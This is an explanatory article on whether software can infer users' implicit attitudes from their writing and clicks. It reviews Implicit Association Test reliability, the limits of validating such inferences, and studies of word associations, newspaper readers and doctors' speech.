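# Inferring users' implicit attitudes from their text and behavior

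## What an implicit attitude is and how a system could infer one

Software that records what people write and do can use those records to estimate attitudes they have never stated. Social media feeds, advertising systems and chatbots all hold records that could be used this way. Suppose a user of a news application writes in her profile that she wants to read all sides of political questions. Over the next three months, the application records that she closes every article from one side within a few seconds. It could infer that she dislikes that side. The inference could be wrong, and how to check it depends on what kind of attitude is being inferred.

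### Attitudes, avowals and endorsement

In psychology, an attitude is a favorable or unfavorable evaluation of a person, group, thing or course of action. Attitudes are mental states that nobody can observe, so researchers need an instrument to measure them, most often an interview or a survey (Velicu, Winter and colleagues, 2025, *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?*). An explicit attitude is one that a person reports when asked. An implicit attitude shows in automatic responses, and the person may not report, recognize or accept it.

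Psychologists use indirect measures to infer implicit attitudes from people's performance on a task. Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, list response times, error rates and response frequencies as the usual indicators. The best-known test is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. Someone may recognize "tulip" as a flower faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words. The difference in speed is used to calculate the score.

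An avowal is a sincere statement of what someone values, wants or believes. The sentence in the reader's profile is an avowal if she means it. Endorsement is accepting an attitude as one's own on reflection, as opposed to merely having it. The review *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* describes explicit biases as those that people are generally aware of, endorse and can communicate. These features usually occur together, but someone can be aware of an attitude and able to describe it without endorsing it. For example, a man may notice that he trusts feedback from male colleagues more than the same feedback from women, describe the habit accurately, and think it indefensible.

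### What the application might be inferring

The reader may know that she cannot stand one side's commentators, and may have written the profile sentence because it sounded good. In that case the application has inferred an undisclosed attitude, one she knows about and could put into words but has not shared with the system.

Or she may mean what she wrote in the profile and not know that she treats the two sides differently. She may also have noticed the pattern and attributed it to bad writing. In that case, she would dispute an application's claim that she is averse to that side.

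A more modest claim is that she prefers some articles to others, where "prefers" means only that she tends to stay with them. Economists call this a revealed preference. A system can use it to predict her next click without determining whether dislike, boredom or habit lies behind it, though fast choices are often poor evidence even of what a person prefers.

The log fits all these interpretations, and it also fits explanations that involve no attitude. That side's outlets may have paywalls, or she may have read the same stories elsewhere in the morning. *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) sets two conditions for calling a response to a social group implicitly biased. The cue that marks the group must influence the response, and the person must be unaware of that influence. For this reader, the first condition calls for an experiment, and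 the second is harder to meet. To test the first, the application could show her articles under randomly chosen outlet names and see whether her closing them depends on the name or the text. An ordinary log can't separate the two effects, because outlets differ in style, length and subject as well as name.

### What psychologists disagree about

The oldest view is that implicit attitudes are unconscious. Greenwald and Banaji, who gave the field its first definition in 1995, called them "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience". Much of the evidence for this view came from low correlations between implicit and explicit measures, which one would expect if people cannot see their implicit attitudes. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measurements move together across people, with 0 meaning no linear relation.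 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015, revised 2019) puts the typical correlation between implicit and explicit measures at .2 to .25. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, so a correlation of .2 accounts for 4%.

Gawronski and colleagues object that a low correlation between implicit and explicit scores does not show that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes. Noisy tests lower any correlation, and people may know about a bias but be unwilling to report it. The evidence fits unwillingness rather well, since implicit and explicit scores agree closely among people who care little about controlling prejudiced reactions and hardly at all among people who care a great deal. Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair (2014) tested awareness more directly by asking participants to predict their own Implicit Association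 Test results for several social groups before taking the tests. The median correlation between prediction and result was around .65. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 replications and found a corrected average correlation of .56, with better predictions in the laboratory (.61) than online (.37).

People who accurately predict their scores on a test of implicit attitudes could be making an educated guess, based on what they know about familiar social groups and their own opinions of them. *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* reports four studies, with 4,448 participants, in which the experimenters created new attitudes and pushed the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions. This made participants' stated opinions a misleading guide to their implicit attitudes. Their predictions then either bore no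 relation to their actual scores or were accurate only for participants whose two attitudes agreed. The paper concludes that people infer their implicit attitudes rather than discover them through introspection.

The two sets of results may be compatible. A person has years of her own reactions to learn from when the attitude is toward a familiar group, but almost no evidence when an experimenter has just created the attitude. If this kind of self-knowledge is inference, the reader and the news application are both inferring her attitude from evidence. The application has a more complete record of her clicks, but she has far more evidence of other kinds, including some idea of why she clicked.

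Other psychologists put less weight on consciousness and treat implicit attitudes as automatic associations. De Houwer counts a bias as implicit if it is unconscious, unintentional, efficient or hard to control, and any one of these is enough. Gawronski and colleagues reply that this uses the same word for people who know about their bias and people who don't, although the two groups need different remedies. In Russell Fazio's theory, a person has a single attitude toward a thing rather than separate implicit and explicit ones, and it guides her behavior when she lacks the motive or the opportunity to deliberate. If so, the reader's fast closing would be a better guide to her attitude than her considered statement.

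Not everyone would rank the two that way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that having an attitude means being disposed to speak, feel and act in a whole range of ways, and that someone who shows only part of the range is an in-between case. On this view, the reader partly wants to read all sides, which a yes-or-no label in a database cannot record.

A third group of researchers thinks the scores largely reflect the surrounding culture. Galvan and Payne (2024), in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, give the example of a class that takes the test at the start and end of a semester. The students' rank order changes, but the class average stays nearly the same. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, discuss data from 18 American campuses, where the correlation between first and second test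 was .72 for campus averages and .25 for individuals. Something about the campus seems to persist even though individual scores fluctuate. Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that a trait of individuals, measured with a lot of error, would produce the same pattern, because errors cancel in an average. Payne and colleagues accept the statistics, but the two sides still disagree about whether a score that varies with the setting measures the setting.

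The cultural view complicates inferring attitudes from text, because a user can repeat associations already present in the language without holding the attitude they suggest. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) cites several studies of programs that learn word meanings purely from which words occur near each other. After training on ordinary text, these programs show associations that resemble human test results.

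### From log to label

None of these disputes prevents a developer from building the system. The process has six steps, here with the news reader:

1. **Collect.** The application records text, such as searches and comments, or actions, such as what she opens and when she leaves.
2. **Extract signals.** A program turns the record into quantities, for instance the share of each side's articles that she closes within ten seconds.
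3. **Map the signals to an attitude.** A fixed rule, a statistical model or a language model converts the quantities into a judgment such as "unfavorable toward side B".
4. **Check the result.** The developer compares such judgments with a criterion, an independent measure of the same attitude.
5. **Store it.** The label joins her profile as inferred data, meaning information about her that the system derived and she did not supply.
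6. **Act on it.** The application shows her fewer articles from side B, picks an advertisement or words an answer to suit her.

Mapping turns a pattern into an evaluation, and it can go wrong even when the data are good. Velicu and colleagues gave a timed sorting test to 11,747 researchers at universities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. About a fifth associated questionable practices, such as honorary authorship or citing a colleague to return a favor, with success. The same association could reflect opposite evaluations. A researcher might make it because they approve of honorary authorship, or because they resent others they have seen get ahead by it.

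A language model that does the mapping also has associations of its own. Apsel and Jones had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta pair words with social groups, for example career and family words with men's and women's names. They scored the answers from −1 to 1, with 0 for no stereotyped pattern. The average across fifteen stereotypes was 0.49. It fell to 0.30 when the models reasoned before answering, almost entirely because scores dropped for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The experiment doesn't establish that such a model would misread a reader, because pairing words is very different from judging a person and developers have since released newer models, but it does give developers reason to check for this.

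Acting on the label also changes the later evidence. If the application stops showing her articles from side B, she has fewer chances to finish one and prove the label wrong.

### Why the criterion is the weak step

If a person has an attitude they haven't disclosed, the simplest check in principle is to ask them. They know the answer, though they may not give it frankly. In bogus pipeline experiments, participants who believe that the experimenter can detect inaccurate answers give reports closer to their implicit scores, which suggests that people otherwise hold something back. Privacy and a well-phrased question can reduce that problem. Corneille and Gawronski argue that self-reports are most often the better measure in any case, and it is hard to see what would work better than a frank answer when the person already knows about the attitude.

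A preference inferred from a user's choices can be checked against her later choices. If the system predicts that she will keep closing articles from one side of a debate, and she does, the prediction was right, but only about her closing articles.

With an implicit attitude, the user's answer no longer settles whether the inference is right. If the application tells her that she is averse to side B and she says no, the application may be mistaken, or it may have found an attitude she does not recognize or would rather not admit. Her answer doesn't show which of these is true, and Gawronski and colleagues warn against concluding from such a mismatch that a person is unaware of the attitude. If she says yes, she may simply be taking the application's word for it. She may also accept the finding but reject the label, because the cut-offs between a "slight" and a "strong" preference are conventions.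 People who predict their own test scores well can still be surprised by the wording of the feedback.

A developer could check the inference against something other than her word. She could take the Implicit Association Test, but its scores are an unreliable measure of a single person. The developer could also use her behavior, but the reasoning would be circular if the application inferred the aversion from the articles she closed and then cited those same articles as proof. The developer would need to use different behavior, such as how she rates the same argument under two different bylines. Even a difference in those ratings would show a bias without showing that she is unaware of it.

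Gawronski and colleagues suggest testing for unawareness by elimination. If people are strongly motivated and able to control a bias but still show it, they are most likely unaware of it. The reader's profile is some evidence that she wants to be even-handed, but three seconds with an article gives her little opportunity to control a bias. We therefore can't rule out from her log that she knows about the habit and fails to control it.

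Where a criterion exists, developers report how well the system matches it, as a correlation or a classification accuracy. A correlation describes a whole group and may be a poor guide to any one member. Payne and colleagues put the usual correlation between individual implicit scores and behavior at around .20, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation. Classification accuracy is the share of people whom the system puts in the right category, and it depends heavily on how common the attitude is. If 10 readers in 100 are averse to side B, a program that labels everyone "not averse" is 90% accurate but identifies none of the averse readers. A program that is right about 90% of the averse readers and 90% of the others would flag 9 from each group, so half of the readers it flagged would have no aversion.

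## The Implicit Association Test: measuring attitudes with the person's cooperation

A developer checking whether a program has inferred an implicit attitude correctly would most likely compare its inferences with scores on the Implicit Association Test. *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) found 767 articles that used the test between 2014 and 2018, about five times as many as for any other indirect measure. Because the test is so widely used, psychologists know a good deal about its errors. Those errors matter because an accurate program will look inaccurate when checked against a noisy test.

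### Seven blocks and one score

The test needs the person's cooperation. She sits at a keyboard, knows which two groups the test compares, and follows instructions. Suppose the news reader agrees to take a version about the outlets she reads. Names and words appear on the screen one at a time, and she sorts each with a left or right key. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, describe a standard sequence of seven blocks, which for her would look like this:

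| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Side A outlets | Side B outlets |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Side A or pleasant | Side B or unpleasant |
| 4 | 40 | Side A or pleasant | Side B or unpleasant |
| 5 | 20 | Side B outlets | Side A outlets |
| 6 | 20 | Side B or pleasant | Side A or unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | Side B or pleasant | Side A or unpleasant |

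Other participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, which the program picks at random.

The score, called D, is the difference between her average response times under the two pairings in the combined blocks, divided by the standard deviation of her response times, which measures how much they vary. Say she averages 750 milliseconds when side A shares a key with pleasant words and 870 when side B does, and her standard deviation is 300. Then D is (870 − 750)/300 = 0.40, in favor of side A. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting extreme scores simply because they are slow. Someone with a difference of 240 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 600 would also score 0.40.

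D runs from −2 to 2. Project Implicit, the research website that offers the test to the public, long treated 0.15 as the start of a slight preference, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong. By those cutoffs, the reader has a moderate preference for side A.

The score is relative, so it can't show whether someone who favors side A dislikes side B. She might like both sides and like side A more, so calling her "averse to side B" goes beyond what the test measured. Reading a score of zero as no preference is also an assumption. Greenwald and Lai call it a leap to conclude that equal speeds reflect equally strong associations, though they cite supporting evidence from *Meta-Analytic Use of Balanced Identity Theory*. That paper tested a theory about how a person's attitudes, identities and self-esteem should fit together, and the theory's predictions held up better with the usual zero point than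 with a shifted one.

Because the test depends on cooperation, people can lower their scores by deliberately slowing down in one pairing. Few people think of this unprompted, according to Greenwald and Lai, but most can do it once told how. There is no evidence that people can control a score by speeding up.

### What a second test would show

Greenwald and Lai pooled published estimates of the test's precision. Its internal consistency, meaning how well different parts of a single sitting agree, averaged .80. Its test-retest reliability, the correlation between scores from separate sittings, averaged only .50. Something systematic seems to affect scores in one sitting but not the next, perhaps the person's mood, the surroundings or what she read that morning.

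Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) point out that criticism of the test's low retest stability partly assumes that an implicit attitude is a stable trait. If the attitude itself changes from week to week, a test whose results change with it may be working properly. This defense doesn't apply to a system that stores "averse to side B" in a profile for months, because the system treats the attitude as lasting.

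A correlation of .50 means more when converted into a rate of agreement. Divide everyone who takes the test at the median, so that half are high scorers and half are low. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and two measures correlate at *r*, then the probability that both put a person on the same side of the median is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

We can derive the formula geometrically. We standardize both scores and write the second as *r* times the first plus √(1 − *r*²) times an independent normal variable. If we plot each person with the first score on one axis and the independent variable on the other, the points form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction from the center. People above the median on both measures lie in a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*), and people below it on both lie in an equal wedge opposite. Together, the two wedges cover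 the share of the circle that the formula gives.

With a test-retest correlation of *r* = .50, 67% of people score on the same side of the median both times, compared with 50% expected by chance.

In *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2023) examined how much of a person's score is stable. Across three studies, 960 participants each took several tests, in one session or over several. Half of the variance in scores reflected individual differences, and the researchers concluded that a single test is inadequate for estimating a person's trait bias.

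A person's stable attitude accounts for only half the variance in a single test, which limits how closely any program that reads text can match the test's results. Even a program that measured each person's stable attitude perfectly would have a correlation of at most √0.5, or .71, with the test. It would place people on the same side of the median as the test only 75% of the time. A developer who saw that figure might conclude that the program was wrong about a quarter of its users, even though it had made no mistakes.

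A more realistic text measure might correlate with the test at .30. It would agree with a single test about 60% of the time, ten percentage points better than chance. Part of the shortfall comes from measurement error in the test. Correcting for that error by dividing .30 by .71 gives an estimated correlation of .42 with the stable attitude, which corresponds to 64% agreement. Researchers who compare doctors' scores with their recorded speech face the same limit.

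The ceiling assumes that the program detects only the stable attitude. Text written just before the test might also reflect whatever was affecting the person that day, and a program could then do better than 75%. It would predict the test score more accurately but would not measure the lasting attitude any better.

Averaging repeated tests reduces the noise in the score. In the studies by Carpenter and colleagues, combining several tests roughly doubled the variance that the scores shared with explicit measures, which is about the most one could expect if half of the variance in a single score is noise. Under the standard formula for averaging, the stable share of the variance would rise from half to two-thirds with two tests and to 80% with four, if the errors are independent. The perfect program would then agree with the four-test average 85% of the time. A developer could build a respectable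 criterion this way, but would have to persuade people to take the same test on four occasions.

### The margin of error for one person

Cummins and Hussey estimated the margin of error for individual scores using records from 23,413 visitors to Project Implicit. For each person, they recalculated the score 2,000 times, each time using trials drawn at random from that person's own test, with repeats allowed. The spread of the results shows how much the score depended on a few fast or slow responses.

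On the race version of the test, a score of 0 had a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.38. A score of 0.35, the old threshold for "moderate", had an interval from 0.02 to 0.68, so someone with that label could have almost no preference or a strong one. A "strong" score of 0.65 had an interval from 0.36 to 0.94. The Implicit Association Test still did better than the other five indirect measures in the comparison.

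These intervals cover noise within a sitting but not changes between sittings. A standard formula for the standard error includes both. It multiplies the standard deviation of scores across people by √(1 − *r*), where *r* is the retest reliability. Figures for 3.3 million Americans in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024) imply a standard deviation of about 0.44 for the race test. With a reliability of .50, the standard error is 0.31 and the 95% interval extends 0.61 in each direction. If the reader's test behaved like the race test, her score of 0.40 would have an interval from −0.21 to 1.01, which would be consistent with anything from a slight preference for side B to a strong preference for side A.

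### Agreement with what people say

The low correlation between test scores and self-reports varies with the topic. Hofmann and colleagues combined 126 samples in *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the implicit association test* (2005) and found an average of .24. Brian Nosek's 2005 study of 57 different tests found .36. In the race data that Morehouse and Banaji analyze, the correlation is .30 across all respondents, .21 among White Americans and .17 among Black Americans.

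Greenwald and Lai report that several reviews found weaker agreement between the test and people's own accounts on socially sensitive topics, such as attitudes toward stigmatized groups. Political parties and consumer products are less sensitive, so the news reader's test would probably agree with her own account better than a race test would, and the developer would have less need for the test.

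Researchers disagree about how much measurement error lowers these correlations. Morehouse and Banaji cite a model that corrects for this error and estimates a correlation of .47 between implicit and explicit race attitudes. They conclude that the two are related but distinct. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack gives a corrected figure of .8 in a manuscript with Alicia Howard, republished beneath Replication Index's *Why You Should Not Trust Your Project Implicit Feedback*. If the correlation is .47, explicit attitudes account for about a fifth of the variation in implicit ones, and the rest could include many attitudes that people do not report. If it is .8, they account for almost two-thirds, and a private, well-phrased question would recover most of what the test measures.

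Even at the lower figure, the remainder need not be unconscious. Hofmann and colleagues list four other possible explanations. People may be unwilling to answer frankly, they may retrieve different information from memory for the two tasks, they may respond to features of the tasks themselves, or the two measures may concern different things.

### Scores and behavior

Agreement with self-reports would matter less if the test predicted behavior. Three large reviews have pooled the evidence, and the average correlation between test scores and behavior is lower in each successive review.

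In *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), Greenwald and colleagues compared test scores with behavior, judgments and physiological responses on a range of topics, and found an average correlation of .274. The average for self-reports was higher, at .361, but their correlations varied more and were weaker on sensitive subjects. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination*, reviewed only bias between racial and ethnic groups and found a correlation of .14. They concluded that the test is a poor predictor of who will discriminate against whom, and no better than explicit measures. The largest review, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), covered 217 research reports and found an average correlation of .097.

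The last two columns below are calculated from the correlations. The final column gives the share of people the test and the behavior would place on the same side of the median.

| Review | Samples | Participants | Correlation | Variance accounted for | Same side of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* | 184 | 14,900 | .274 | 7.5% | 59% |
| Oswald and colleagues | 86 | 17,470 | .14 | 2.0% | 54% |
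| Kurdi and colleagues | 253 | 36,071 | .097 | 0.9% | 53% |

Greenwald and Lai warn against reading the decline as a sign that the test is getting worse. The later reviews left out topics such as politics and consumer choice, where correlations tend to be higher. Researchers may also have been less willing to publish weak results in the early years, and later reviewers may have searched more widely.

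The averages are small, but Kurdi and colleagues found that the correlations differed greatly between studies. They also found that implicit and explicit measures each added predictive value beyond the other, with standardized weights of .14 and .11, respectively, in a joint model.

A test seems to predict behavior better when it closely matches that behavior. Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021), in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, built a hair-texture test that showed drawings of the same Black women's faces with either straight or curly hair. White American participants also read about a real legal case in which a Black plaintiff alleged discrimination over her natural hair. Their scores on the hair test predicted how much they supported her, even after the researchers controlled for two explicit scales and the ordinary race test. For the news reader,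 a test about side B's economics columnists should be better than a test about side B in general at predicting whether she closes their articles. A narrow label would probably be more useful to the application than a broad one such as "averse to side B".

The reviews mostly did not find that the test does best with quick, unconsidered actions, although Fazio's theory predicts that it would. Greenwald and Lai count eight checks of whether the test correlates less with self-reports or behavior when responses are more controllable, and only one found that it does. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that closing something quickly is a purer sign of an implicit attitude than writing a slow, careful comment.

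A correlation between test scores and behavior does not show that the attitude causes the behavior. Forscher, Lai and their coauthors (2019) pooled studies in which experimenters shifted people's scores, and found that the shifts did not account for changes in behavior. The same upbringing or surroundings might shape both the score and the behavior. If so, the score could still help predict what someone will do, but changing it would do little to change their behavior.

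### Should people get individual results?

For years, Project Implicit told visitors that their responses suggested a slight, moderate or strong preference. Schimmack argues on Replication Index that these labels look like a diagnosis, while the warnings about them are on separate pages that many visitors never open. He wants the site to print a margin of error beside each score, as opinion polls do. The margin would often cover several labels, and sometimes preferences in opposite directions.

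Project Implicit's executive director, Amy Jin Johnson, replied that the site had expanded its explanations since 2022. She pointed to a disclaimer stating that the universities and researchers behind the site do not claim that the suggested interpretations are valid. Her reply does not address the point about margins of error, and it is odd to give people a personal result without claiming that its interpretation is valid. Cummins and Hussey report, and welcome, that the site has since revised its feedback and no longer makes such judgments.

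Schimmack argues that the test has problems other than random noise. He and Howard compared the race test with three other indirect measures and a self-report, using a collection of data that Cummins and Hussey later analyzed. They estimated that attitudes toward Black people account for 29% of the variance in White participants' race scores, compared with Schimmack's earlier estimates of 10% to 20%. Among Black participants, the scores had no relation to attitudes toward either group. Schimmack and Howard acknowledge that they adjusted the model repeatedly to fit the data, had relatively few Black participants, and could not check the result on a separate sample.

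If the 29% figure is right, however, the maximum agreement between inferences from text and the test is even lower. A program that inferred White users' attitudes toward Black people perfectly would correlate with the race test at .54 and agree with it 68% of the time. Repeating the test wouldn't raise these figures, because whatever else it measures would affect every repetition.

Morehouse and Banaji defend the race test on different grounds. In their data, 65% of respondents showed an implicit preference for White over Black people, while only 29% reported one. Scores also differed between groups, as one would expect, with 71% of White Americans and 33% of Black Americans showing an implicit preference for their own group. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which scores correlated with activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, when people looked at unfamiliar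 Black faces.

Morehouse and Banaji's most practical evidence comes from comparing regions. American regions with stronger average bias also have larger gaps between Black and White residents in school suspensions, upward mobility, traffic stops, police use of lethal force and infant birth weight. Regional averages can be precise even when individual scores are not, because errors cancel in an average. Morehouse and Banaji say that these averages reflect discrimination that "cannot otherwise be explained". This claim is stronger than a correlation can support, since a region's history could produce both the scores and the gaps.

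The regional results do little to weaken Schimmack's objection to individual feedback. A resident of a region with a high average could have any score, and her score could change next week. Greenwald, who invented the test with two colleagues, and Lai take a similar view. They call the test's reliability satisfactory for studies of correlations but "problematic for individual diagnostic uses". They give the example of a version that measures how strongly people associate themselves with death or suicide. It predicted the odds of a suicide attempt over the following six months, but they say it is probably not reliable enough to justify using it to predict an individual's imminent attempt.

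An application that labels its users is also judging individuals. A developer would have a much better chance of success using text to estimate the average attitude in a city and checking the estimate against average scores there. The same evidence wouldn't justify labeling any particular resident.

### Personal attitudes or common word associations

*Modelling the IAT* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2012) suggests that the test may also pick up shallow word associations in the language instead of a person's deeply held attitudes. The paper counted how often the words for various groups occur near positive and negative words in a huge collection of web text, then compared the counts with the results of 16 studies that used the test, with 1,825 participants in all. The stronger the association in the text, the larger the bias people tended to show.

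Morehouse and Banaji read similar findings as support for the test. They describe a study in which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues examined a program trained on 840 billion words and word fragments from the internet. The program placed European American names closer than African American names to pleasant words, matching the direction of human scores. Morehouse and Banaji take this to show that the bias exists in the culture as well as in people's minds.

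Nosek and Hansen tested the cultural explanation in 2008 with more than 100,000 participants and 95 topics. They asked people what they thought about each topic, and what "most people" and their culture thought. People's own stated attitudes predicted their scores, but their beliefs about their culture did not. Nosek and Hansen still considered culture the most likely source of the associations, which people may absorb without being able to describe the culture accurately.

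Both sets of findings could be right, because Lynott and colleagues explain why the average bias is larger for some topics than for others, while Nosek and Hansen's result concerns why one person scores higher than another on the same topic. Culture might determine the average bias, while personal attitudes account for some of the differences between people.

A developer checking a program has to test whether it can predict differences between individuals, not just the group's average. A language model trained on ordinary text already carries the common associations, so it could guess a group's typical score without reading the user's text. On the race test, labeling every White American "prefers White people" would match 71% of their results. Splitting scores at the group's median removes this advantage, because giving everyone the same label is then right only half the time.

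## Doctors' speech and written stories: looking for implicit attitudes in words

A program can use a large collection of text to predict fairly well a population's average score on the Implicit Association Test. There is much less evidence that it could predict one writer's score, and most of it comes from two sets of recordings of doctors talking to patients. Psychologists who study motives have had more success with short stories, though they check their results differently.

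### Predicting a population's average score

Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, started from a program trained on a huge collection of news articles. The program assigns each word a vector, which is a list of 300 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The standard method compares the vectors directly. For flowers and insects, it calculates

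[s(flower, pleasant) − s(flower, unpleasant)] − [s(insect, pleasant) − s(insect, unpleasant)]

where s is the average similarity between two sets of words, measured as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A positive result means that flower words keep more pleasant company than insect words.

Bhatia and Walasek added people's ratings of 13,915 words on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a word's rating from its vector, then applied it to the topics of 95 tests, such as dogs and cats or astrology and science. The predicted difference in pleasantness correlated at .51 with the average test score and accounted for 26% of the variation between topics, twice as much as the standard method. Participants' stated preferences accounted for 24%, and the two together for 41%, so the text contained information about average scores that people's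 reports did not.

However, each of the 95 data points is a topic, so the model's number for dogs and cats is the same for a dog breeder as for someone a dog bit as a child. Bhatia and Walasek say that their results have no bearing on whether the test measures differences between individuals.

Language may predict averages because people absorb associations from the words around them, whatever they think about the topic. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, tested this with verbs such as "cause". People rate "cause" as neutral, but the words that most often follow it include "death", "problems" and "damage". Participants judged whether something was positive or negative just after seeing a verb. Neutral verbs that usually precede bad things sped up negative judgments, much as openly negative verbs like "hate" did. Neutral verbs that don't usually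 precede bad things, like "reply", did not.

The participants in these experiments did not need to disapprove of causing things. If ordinary word use is enough to produce an automatic response, the news reader could have a negative association with side B partly because the people and publications around her mention it alongside negative words.

*Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* (Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models, in 675 variants, with response times from more than 800,000 people in Britain and the United States. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. Many of the models correlated well with human behavior, but large language models often correlated in the opposite direction from simpler programs that learn word vectors. A developer therefore can't assume that a modern chatbot will work as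 well as the older programs. Companies train chatbots to avoid stereotypes, which might reverse some associations, but Apsel and Jones still got stereotyped answers when they asked such models to pair words with groups. The direction may depend on how researchers extract the association.

Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, tried to separate explicit from implicit bias in text. They counted a sentence toward explicit bias if it named a category with an evaluative word, as in "flowers are beautiful", and toward implicit bias if it instead named an example of the category, as in "roses are beautiful". Software then scored each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. On English Wikipedia, the explicit score favored African Americans and the implicit score favored European Americans, which resembles the gap between results from questionnaires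 and from the Implicit Association Test.

People write sentences about roses and sentences about flowers deliberately, so it is hard to see why those about roses should be more automatic. Personal names also appear in different kinds of sentences from the names of ethnic groups, and this alone could produce a gap. The method would be difficult to apply to one person, because even the smallest set of sentences behind a score contained 10,485, each of which had to mention the right topic and an evaluative word.

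### Daily Mail and Guardian readers

If people absorb associations from language, readers of different newspapers might score differently on the Implicit Association Test. Lynott, Walsh and colleagues (2019), in *Are You What You Read?*, tested this in a preregistered study of 76 people who preferred the Daily Mail and 84 who preferred the Guardian. The researchers counted how often words for immigrants appeared on the same page as positive and negative words on each newspaper's website. They then built an immigration version of the test from words that appeared with negative words relatively more often in the Daily Mail than in the Guardian.

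Daily Mail readers averaged 0.91 and Guardian readers 0.79, with higher scores meaning more negative associations with immigration. The difference was in the expected direction but narrowly missed statistical significance. If the two readerships did not differ, a gap at least this large would turn up 6.2% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. In a follow-up analysis of people who read their newspaper at least once a week, the averages were 0.91 and 0.75, and that probability was 1.3%.

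Both groups averaged well above 0.65, the old cutoff for a strong preference, so the difference between them is small compared with the preference they share. Newspaper choice accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores. A guess at a participant's preferred newspaper based only on the test score would be right about 56% of the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is halfway between the two averages. The same calculation gives 70% for a direct question about whether immigration was too high.

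The study can't show that newspapers cause the difference, because people who already have negative associations may choose to read the Daily Mail. It also measured what people read, whereas a chatbot or a comment section records what they write.

### What doctors with higher bias scores say

To learn whether people's words reveal their implicit attitudes, researchers need to measure both in the same people. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, but there is very little of it. In *Examining the relationships among physician implicit bias, language, and Hispanic patient satisfaction*, Wolsiefer, Stone and colleagues (2025) count only three studies of how physicians' implicit bias relates to their verbal behavior, two of which examined word choice.

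Both used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that looks up each word in a dictionary of categories, such as pronouns, anxiety words or words about work. It then reports the percentage of words in each category. The program ignores context, so a doctor who tells a patient "don't worry" may score for anxiety just like one who says "I'm worried".

*Physician Racial Bias and Word Use during Racially Discordant Medical Interactions* (Hagiwara, Slatcher and colleagues, 2016) studied recordings of 18 non-Black primary care physicians with 117 Black patients. Physicians with stronger implicit racial bias used anxiety words and words like "we" and "our" more often.

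Wolsiefer's team made a larger set of recordings at the University of Arizona between 2015 and 2017, covering 53 resident physicians (doctors training in a specialty after medical school) and 291 Hispanic patients. Before the visits, each resident took two versions of the Implicit Association Test. One paired Hispanic and White faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. The other paired them with words such as "cooperative" and "resistant", to measure the stereotype that Hispanic patients ignore medical advice. The two scores correlated at .64, and the researchers averaged them. They published their first analysis of the residents' words in 2023.

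| | Hagiwara and colleagues | Arizona analysis of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 18 primary care physicians | 53 residents |
| Patients | 117 Black patients | 291 Hispanic patients |
| More frequent with higher bias | "We" words; anxiety words | Question words; work words |
| Less frequent with higher bias | None reported | Prepositions; words about the future, time and relativity |

The relativity category covers words such as "area" and "bend" and overlaps with the time category, so the six Arizona categories are not six separate findings. None of the six appears in the earlier study's results.

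The words can also be interpreted in more than one way. Wolsiefer and colleagues note that "we" can express shared group membership, but in some contexts it is a sign of coldness. A doctor who often uses work words may be concentrating on the task or may feel powerful. A researcher could therefore explain a result for almost any word category after seeing it, so these explanations are weak support for the findings.

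### Why the two lists differ

Small samples could produce two lists with nothing in common even if some of the words were real signs of bias. Each doctor has only one bias score, so the number of doctors limits the precision, however many patients each doctor sees. In a simple test that treats each doctor as one data point, a correlation between bias and a word category has to reach about .47 to be significant with 18 doctors, and about .27 with 53.

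Suppose the true correlation between a word category and test scores is .30, which would be respectable for such a noisy test. A study of 18 doctors would detect it about 22% of the time, and a study of 53 about 59% of the time. The chance that both would detect it is only 13%. If a category is missing from one study's list, that is therefore weak evidence that it is unrelated to test scores. A small study that does detect a correlation will also tend to overestimate it, because with 18 doctors only correlations above .47 are statistically significant.

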